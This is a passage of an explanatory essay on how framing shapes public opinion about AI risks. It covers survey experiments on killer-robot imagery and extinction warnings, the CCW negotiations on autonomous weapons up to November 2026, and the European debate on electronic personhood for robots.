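Carpenter objected to this design in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Human Rights Watch had appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz had concluded that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violated the clause. Carpenter argued that leading questions can't measure the public conscience, and that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured the weapons. None described robots going haywire or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that public opinion was already negative, so the interesting test was whether good news about the weapons would soften it. Horowitz also pointed out that most people know little about the subject and form their opinions from what politicians and campaigners tell them.

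Carpenter's neutral question is probably better for measuring a settled moral belief. But Horowitz's design is closer to a public debate, which consists largely of people giving an audience one-sided reasons. The study shows that opposition can weaken when people hear the case for the weapons, but it can't show which would win if people heard both sides.

*Algorithmic Aversion* describes an experiment that quantified one of those reasons. In June 2022 the researchers gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could strike a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a human pilot or with one that chose its own target. Given no further information, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone. Among people who read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of preferring it doubled, bringing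 the share to roughly 13 percent. When the story gave the piloted drone a modestly higher risk of such mistakes, the odds rose another tenfold, bringing the share to about 60 percent. A much larger gap in risk had no significant further effect, and a sizeable minority still preferred the human pilot.

A separate group of 300 people guessed, on average, that the risk of hitting the wrong target was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Many people in the main experiment who chose the human pilot said they doubted that a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter. That concern is close to the argument in Human Rights Watch's 2012 report and very different from the fear of a machine with a will of its own.

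These respondents took the error rates on trust, as people in experiments do, so they would presumably have reacted the same way to false ones. A manufacturer that overstated its drone's accuracy might therefore shift opinion much further than a campaigner who used a lurid name, though few people would call the manufacturer's claim alarmist.

### Frightening pictures and frightening articles

Carpenter's tests changed only a few words, while *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) added pictures. In March 2020, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both claims, and the rest read neither. Participants also saw either no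 pictures or one of three sets: the Amazon Echo and the logo of Apple's Siri; two friendly household robots; or a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film.

The researchers combined answers to three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, into a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 4 (complete support). People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and people who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. That gap is statistically significant but small, about a sixth of the ordinary spread in answers. People who read no claim averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either group.

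The pictures had no significant effect by themselves and mattered only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI couldn't tell what a picture alone was supposed to mean. The half-point gap probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups, and some groups will land at the extremes by chance. Still, a picture of the Terminator may affect readers more when the article below it is about the end of humanity than when it is about warehouse robots.

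A whole article might have more effect than a single sentence. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, reported an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable permanent damage. The experiment divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read versions of an article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group served as a control.

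The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 percent of its readers rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers also found this version less credible, which limited its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with no significant differences between them. The hopeful article had the highest average, apparently because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work. However, the frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. Fear may be more useful for building support to stop a technology than to have an agency supervise it. This reading is tentative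 because it rests on one student project with only one article per tone, and Johanna admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A common objection to extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords similarly said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence were important but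 might also draw attention away from present harms.

The objection combines a claim about ordinary people's concern with a claim about what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

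In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

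This is how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines:

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

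An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

Most ratings of present harms rose slightly after people read the extinction headlines, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. In the first experiment, reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, as if bad news about one risk made AI seem worse in general. The exception was in May, when the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale. That fall only just missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. Judging by the June figures, any real fall was probably no bigger than about 0.2 points.

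The article's title is a little stronger than these results support. Hoes and Gilardi's wording in the text, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which also seems right. Participants needed little reminding of present harms, since every group in the June experiment rated them as more likely than existential ones and rated AI as more capable of causing them.

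The claim about institutions needs separate evidence, because legislators and funders have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about institutions into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention from present harms. A simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT increased investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Another step is that the warnings give technology executives a prominent place in the debate. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from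 current harms, but it questions whether the warnings made them prominent. It also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

These are good reasons to doubt the argument, but they don't show that institutions weren't distracted. A proper test would compare hearings, staff and grants before and after the warnings of 2023, and it would need a definition of distraction. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings it holds thirty a year, and fifteen are about present harms. A critic of the warnings could call this distraction because the share of hearings about present harms fell from all to half, while a defender could point out that the number of those hearings rose from ten to fifteen.

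### Jobs, children and electricity

If people already worry more about present harms, campaigners might do better by talking about those. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It compared eighteen messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

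Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, but a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Each theme had only three messages, so some of the ranking may depend on how they were written.

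The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They think the risk of extinction is real, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction messages fail. But they did have a strategy to promote, which is to use worry about jobs and children to win testing requirements, audits and liability rules that would later help against catastrophes too.

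Their method also only ranks the eighteen messages, so it doesn't measure whether the top one would get anybody to sign anything or whether the bottom one is still persuasive. People in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so it is surprising that jobs ranked first. Johanna's experiment, which compared readers with a control group, found that an article about extinction did raise support for regulation, so an extinction message can have an effect even if it ranks below a message about children.

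A concrete message isn't necessarily accurate, either. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They expect such a case to make these deaths seem more common than they may be. They still recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to raise the issue's importance to the public. A true story used this way can mislead people about the size of a risk, much as the unflagged vaccine stories on Facebook did.

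*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is a better test of a sober, specific message. The researchers gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either one of two short texts on AI and the environment or no text. One text described how AI can save energy in buildings and monitor the environment, and the other described AI's electricity use and carbon emissions. Both can be true, so this is framing in Entman's sense, and neither text mentions robots or an apocalypse.

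On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. It was 42 without any text, rose by about 5 points after the negative text, and fell by about 4 after the positive one, though the fall may have been due to chance. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

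The negative text changed people's beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed their policy preferences. The largest change in policy preferences was a 15-point rise in support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, among people who had just read about AI saving energy in buildings. Brodeur and colleagues think this may be because the text closely matched the subsidy. If they are right, a campaigner who wants a particular law should describe the specific problem it addresses, which is also the honest way to argue for it.

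The negative electricity text moved support for regulation by a little under 3 percent of the scale. In the experiment with pictures, the sentence about the end of humanity moved support for AI by a little over 2 percent, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the more alarming message had a larger effect.

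### Between a survey answer and a law

Few people seem to need to be frightened before they will support AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features, to measure how each feature affects support. Before choosing, everyone read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, although the preference was not statistically significant in China.

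People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether a framing could make people see it as riskier, so they can't say that more fear would produce more support. They found no link between political ideology and support for regulation. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, did find a link with political alignment in a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany, and a strong link with whether people thought the existing rules were adequate. An alarming message might therefore work differently in a country where the parties disagree about AI.

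The public lacks a sense of urgency about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Experiments on framing mostly measure whether people support or oppose something, or how risky they think it is. They provide less evidence about how high people would rank AI on a list of national problems, which is what the early agenda-setting researchers measured.

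The experiments also expose people to fewer competing messages than public debate does, where a warning usually gets a reply. Work by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, cited by Bingaman and colleagues, suggests that opposing frames can cancel each other out and leave people near the middle. Bingaman and colleagues tested this by giving one group both the hopeful and the frightening sentence. That group averaged 2.55, between the other two groups, but the differences were too small to confirm that the sentences had cancelled out.

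The researchers also didn't measure how long the effects last. They recorded opinions in the same sitting in which people read the text or saw the pictures. *Algorithmic Aversion* included a second survey a month later, but the researchers used it to ask about human dignity, not to check whether the first effects had lasted. A legislature can take years to pass a law, so an effect that fades within days would matter little unless people kept hearing the message. Repetition might strengthen the effect or make people tire of the message.

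Even a lasting change in opinion may not change the law. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Jason Barabas showing that when the public doesn't think an issue is important, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, a majority of Americans supported a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, but the Senate committee's 2026 draft largely backed the weapons.

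## Killer robots and the treaty talks in Geneva

In May 2014, diplomats met in Geneva to discuss killer robots under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Senate committee could vote on its draft, but the CCW, which now has 128 member countries, decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The diplomats called their subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems" rather than "killer robots."

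Progress was slow. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) adds that the group of 2020 and 2021 could not agree on the report it was due to submit to the convention's members. In 2023 those members asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" and gave it until 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

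### A function, not a type of robot

Campaign posters show the killer robot as an object that an inspector could find in a warehouse, but autonomy is something a weapon does, perhaps only some of the time. A drone with a camera, an explosive charge and a radio link might spend the morning marking vehicles on a screen while an operator decides which one to hit. If the enemy jams the radio that afternoon, the software might pick a vehicle itself and steer the drone into it. Someone examining the wreckage would struggle to tell whether a person had chosen the target.

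In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compare the campaign with two earlier ones that succeeded, against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They argue that it ran into trouble because it copied a strategy that didn't suit its subject. Almost any weapon can acquire some autonomy, and the degree can change from one task to the next. Last-ditch defence systems were engaging targets autonomously decades ago, without any AI. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds something to attack, already counted as fully autonomous when Rosert and Sauer wrote.

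The early debate roughly followed the robot picture. Rosert and Sauer describe how it dealt in humanlike descriptions of machines and philosophical questions about cognition and free will, and only gradually turned to what the humans and the machine each do during an attack. US military policy had used a better definition since 2012, based on whether a machine both selects and engages a target without human intervention. The campaign and the Red Cross committee later adopted the same approach. Bode and Huelss quote a 2016 version from Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur, which covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention".

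That definition doesn't require a face, a will or even AI. Diplomats still took years to settle on something similar. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. Even that wording was provisional, because nothing counted as agreed until the diplomats had agreed on everything.

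The robot picture is probably only partly to blame for the lost time. The word "autonomous" raises questions about free will even without Hollywood's influence. Governments that wanted no treaty also had good reason to keep arguing over definitions.

The functional definition described the danger more accurately but made a ban harder to write. A treaty can ban landmines, which states can count and destroy, more easily than a software setting that an army could switch on during a battle. Rosert and Sauer add that campaigners usually win by drawing a clear line between disgraceful weapons and acceptable ones, but that autonomy offers no such line and leaves no characteristic wound.

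### Meaningful human control

Article 36, the small British group that first called for a ban, eased this problem by proposing "meaningful human control", the requirement that people sufficiently understand and influence each use of force. This shifts the question for diplomats from what sort of machine the weapon is to whether the commander knows what it will attack, over what area and for how long, and whether anyone can call it off.

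This corrects the most serious error in the robot picture, the idea that the weapon has a will of its own. Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to go further and replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep humans in control. The campaign had started to do so in a 2019 paper on what a treaty should contain. They also wanted the campaign to rely less on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, and more on the argument that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity.

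A requirement of control can be nearly empty, though. An army might give an officer at a screen ten seconds for each target and call that human control. Rosert and Sauer call the concept "still quite fuzzy" and say most governments pay lip service to it. Yet some governments evidently found it demanding enough to resist. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, describes the two countries objecting to references to human control during an earlier round. By September 2025 the working phrase had become "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and states were still debating its meaning, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). "Context-appropriate" arguably leaves a commander more discretion than "meaningful" did.

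### Blinding lasers and landmines

The laser case shows that a campaign can suffer when its target is thought futuristic. When governments first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, they classed them as future weapons, which seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. In the next attempt, campaigners treated the lasers as a separate issue. The weapon was still new, but everyone could imagine going blind. From 1989 to 1991 the Red Cross committee held four expert meetings on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It relied on persuading governments and did not try to rouse the public.

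The United States went from opposing a ban on blinding lasers to leading support for one, and it got the narrower wording it wanted, which covers only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. States adopted the ban by consensus in October 1995, before armies had fielded the lasers in any numbers. It remains the only outright weapons ban negotiated within the CCW.

Campaigners against landmines faced nearly the opposite problem. Armies had used mines for generations and regarded them as lawful, defensive and indispensable. Campaigners answered with photographs of people who had lost limbs, data from field hospitals, and studies that found mines had little effect on how conflicts ended. The CCW produced only a weak compromise. Canada then led talks outside the UN. In these talks, only states that already supported a ban could vote, and two-thirds of the participants could carry a decision.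 China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text. States signed the treaty in December 1997, 14 months after the talks began.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public could picture | Soldiers blinded for life | Civilians without limbs | Robots from films |
| Legal basis of the case | Ban on unnecessary suffering | Duty to spare civilians | Mainly human control, not yet a binding rule of its own |
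| Major powers | US came to lead the support | Mostly absent or hostile | US and Russia resisted |
| How states decided | Consensus | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | Unspecified "instrument", experts to report in 2028 |

The three cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a name. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the factors by importance.

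They also remark in passing that campaigners against landmines presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". The treaty that followed has almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and has led to the clearance of millions of them. If the remark is right, the campaign misled people about who the mines were most likely to hurt and still produced one of the most effective arms control treaties.

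Rosert and Sauer offer little support for the remark. They give no figures and cite only one article, *(Re)presenting landmines from protector to enemy* (de Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander, 1998), which mainly argues that the campaigners succeeded because they redefined landmines as a humanitarian issue. They could have done that without misleading anybody. Beier, in *Dangerous Terrain*, likewise traces the success to the case that mines are inherently indiscriminate. That is true whether soldiers or farmers step on them more often, because a mine will explode under either.

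Figures from Colombia suggest how the claim that most mine victims are civilians could be wrong at one time and right at another. *The Story They Tell* gives an official estimate of 12,470 people affected by explosive devices and leftover munitions between 1990 and July 2024. Soldiers and other public forces make up 59.5 percent of the victims in the historical data, but since 2019 about 60 percent of each year's victims have been civilians. One country's record can't settle what was true worldwide in the 1990s, but it does show that the claim could have been false in a particular war without being absurd as a claim about mines. The landmine ban is therefore weak evidence that a false claim can produce a good treaty, because the main argument for the ban was true and may have been enough.

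### "These weapons do not exist yet"

Rosert and Sauer call the "killer robots" label a double-edged sword. It conveyed a simple threat and won a lot of coverage, which routinely included a picture of the Terminator. It also made the subject feel like science fiction, and opponents of a ban used that to dismiss the talks as premature speculation about future weapons. The failed laser talks of the 1970s are the best evidence that such a dismissal can work, although the technology had also advanced by the time the second attempt at a ban succeeded.

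People on both sides blamed each other for the references to the Terminator films. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, New Paradigms Forum complains of "endless Terminator tropes" and blames activists for them. But as Carpenter observed, it was the weapons' defenders who brought up the films at the 2014 meeting. Both accounts can be true, because the campaigners had picked a name that made it easy to joke about the films, and their opponents made the jokes.

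Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, who study international politics, compared the first two Terminator films with the written statements that the United States submitted to the talks between 2014 and 2022. They found hopeful stories about what they call "machine guardians", protective machines like the reprogrammed Terminator that defends a boy in the second film. Their reading is interpretive, so it can't show that American officials got the idea from a film. But the campaigners weren't the only people in Geneva with a vivid picture of these weapons. A promise that autonomous weapons will spare civilians can mislead as badly as a picture of a metal skeleton if nobody has tested the weapons. The experiment with the Nigerian drone strike suggests that such a promise may also be more persuasive than a frightening name.

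The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots* in November 2017, the week the governmental experts first met. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, advised on it. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find politicians and students and kill them with small explosive charges. People choose the victims and build and release the drones, which have no will of their own, so the film describes the cause of the danger much better than *The Terminator* does.

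Critics of the film "Slaughterbots" mostly disputed the size and likelihood of the threat. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 policy, argued in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the story depended on several doubtful assumptions. Governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass killing, nobody could have an effective defence, and terrorists would have to get hold of them in large numbers. Russell and three colleagues replied that the danger lay in how cheaply a few people could kill a great many. They also reported that senior defence officials had dismissed the risk because their experts didn't expect the "Skynet thing" to happen, though that scenario had nothing to do with people using drones as weapons. In this case, the Skynet image got in the way of a more accurate picture of the danger.

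Nine years later, each side can claim to have been partly right. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The claim that "these weapons do not exist yet" was already doubtful in 2017, given the Harpy, and is now untenable, but the massacres shown in the film still haven't happened.

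### Software that recommends targets

Another complaint is that the robot picture led people to watch for machines that fire by themselves while armies adopted software that identifies targets for humans to fire at. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, says the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Nobody can say whether the targets were checked carefully without knowing how many people checked them, but the danger of automation bias is obvious.

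A system that assists with targeting falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a human approves each strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists platforms that assist with targeting and decisions among the military uses of AI that have outpaced regulation. It argues that the rules proposed for autonomous weapons were not designed for modern AI, whose decisions can be hard to interpret.

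So there is a gap, but it's less clear that the robot picture caused it. Negotiators did consider AI target recommendations. The draft before the expert group in September 2026 contained a provision that humans must review military targets identified by AI before an attack. American and Russian diplomats removed it, so they can't have overlooked the danger it addressed.

The functional definition, which began as Pentagon policy, also leaves these systems out. It covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it excludes systems whose target lists a human approves, whatever the campaign's posters look like. The standard of meaningful human control can include them, because one can still ask whether the approving officer has real control. Campaigners have followed that logic. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots,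 included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her warning about the battlefield.

The image of killer robots may still have delayed attention to recommendation software, and the talks might have reached that subject sooner under another name. But there is only weak evidence that the image stopped diplomats from dealing with it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly towards the end. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of which belonged to the CCW, just over half its members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

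The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. To reach consensus, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text in a closed meeting, with about ten legal experts on each delegation. They removed a provision on ethical considerations and the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. They also removed references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target and who was responsible. The report still described human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with international law, as IANS notes.

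The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and the meetings described were closed, but news reports agree on the main events.

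Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

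Negotiators announced the deal an hour later, on 21 November. States will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. Nobody has decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

States had already used the verb "elaborate" in their 2021 mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Over five years, the members moved from elaborating possible measures to elaborating an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

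Russia opposed binding rules most openly. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted them. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

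### What the label can and can't explain

The consensus rule is the most obvious reason for this result, because it lets any one country block an agreement. Russia could refuse a word at three in the morning, and a majority of the membership had to give it up. But the rule doesn't explain why a country objects. States were able to ban blinding lasers under the same rule because the major powers had decided they could do without them.

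The simplest explanation for the objections is that the countries making them want the weapons. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The September deletions also fit this explanation well. Delegations brought ten lawyers each to argue about the word "predictable", which they probably would not have done if they had objected only because they thought the subject was science fiction.

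Battlefield use has both helped and hurt the case for a treaty. It refuted the argument that the weapons didn't exist, and it probably helped to win over some of the states that joined the majority. But it also gave armies weapons that they could lose under a treaty. If the main obstacle had been that "killer robots" sounded like science fiction, resistance should have weakened as the weapons became real. The military powers barely changed their positions, although overall support grew from 30 CCW members that favoured a ban in 2020 to 66 that were ready to negotiate in 2026, and being ready to negotiate is a weaker commitment.

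The "killer robots" label could have done more damage earlier. States would have given up the least by accepting a ban in the first years of the talks, before armies had built commands and budgets around autonomous weapons, but that was also when calling a ban "premature" sounded most reasonable. If the label helped opponents delay a ban through those years, the campaign may have lost its best chance. This is speculative, and the major powers could have found other reasons to wait. In 2020 Russia was still questioning whether the subject was ripe for discussion at all.

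Defenders of the name can reply that even if it delayed the talks, there would have been none without it. Rosert and Sauer report that governments agree almost unanimously that autonomous weapons became part of the UN's arms control discussions because of civil society, represented by the campaign. The name gave journalists a reason to cover a technical subject that might have stayed in specialist journals under an accurate name, and ministers presumably heard about it through that coverage.

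The evidence for the campaign's influence is good, but governments credited the organisations, not the name "killer robots". Heyns and the Red Cross committee also discussed the weapons in sober language. Without the label, talks would probably have started later, perhaps by a few years, and with less press coverage. It is harder to believe that they would never have started.

Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving in 2020, partly because too few countries supported a ban and none was leading. They cited an estimate that a new norm starts to spread by itself once about a third of all states back it, including influential ones. More than 70 states is over a third of the UN's 193 members, but most of the influential ones are still missing. The landmine treaty has shown,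 though, that countries may change their behaviour without signing. Rosert and Sauer also suggested staying and changing how the CCW decides, since the convention doesn't strictly require consensus. A majority vote could have launched negotiations in November, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join any resulting treaty.

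## Sentient machines and laws on AI personhood

Legislators in Europe and the United States have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the idea of a machine with a mind. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of whether advanced robots should become "electronic persons". Since 2022, four US states have written into law that an AI system is not a person.

Both debates tend to confuse sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure, with legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing. Dogs feel pain, but the law generally doesn't treat them as persons. A parliament could therefore make a robot a legal person without assuming that it is sentient, or refuse to do so even if it suspected that the robot was.

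### Electronic persons

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the report behind the European resolution. The Parliament's legal affairs committee approved it in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The text opens with people's old fantasies of building intelligent machines, from Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague to the robots of the Czech playwright Karel Čapek.

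A fairly dry problem about compensation follows that opening. Under the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. Suppose a warehouse robot learns a route that nobody programmed and breaks a worker's leg. The manufacturer can say that the robot worked properly when it left the factory, and the owner can say that the staff followed the manual. The Parliament worried that the worker would get no compensation.

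It asked the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into such a fund. The last was a legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated robots, as electronic persons responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

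Delvaux did not believe in sentient robots, although many headlines linked her with robot rights. In an interview that the Parliament published before the vote, she said that robots would never be human, and that they might show empathy but could not feel it. She compared legal personhood for robots to corporate personality and said it was well in the future.

In April 2018, 156 experts in robotics, law and ethics from 14 European countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. Among them was Noel Sharkey, who had been warning about killer robots since 2007. They argued that the Parliament had overrated even the most advanced robots, and that its view was "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They may have been thinking of Sophia, a humanoid robot. Six months earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced that it was granting Sophia citizenship. The Saudi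 government never released any document confirming this, and Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers the announcement a likely publicity stunt.

The charge of science fiction was fair to the resolution's first page but less fair to its proposal, which didn't depend on robots having minds. The proposal had a separate, serious flaw, which was that injured people might not be able to collect compensation. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains that a company earns money and owns things, so a person it harms can collect from it, whereas an AI system has only what its developers set aside for it. Compulsory insurance would help, but nobody knows how much harm to insure against. If the fund ran out, the injured person would have to persuade a court to hold the firm behind the electronic person liable, and courts rarely look past a company to its owners.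 Electronic personhood could easily have become a way for manufacturers to cap their losses.

Delvaux told the news site Politico that she was not sure personhood was a good idea either. But she was increasingly convinced that existing law could not handle self-learning machines, and she wanted every option considered.

### What the Commission did, and the AI Act

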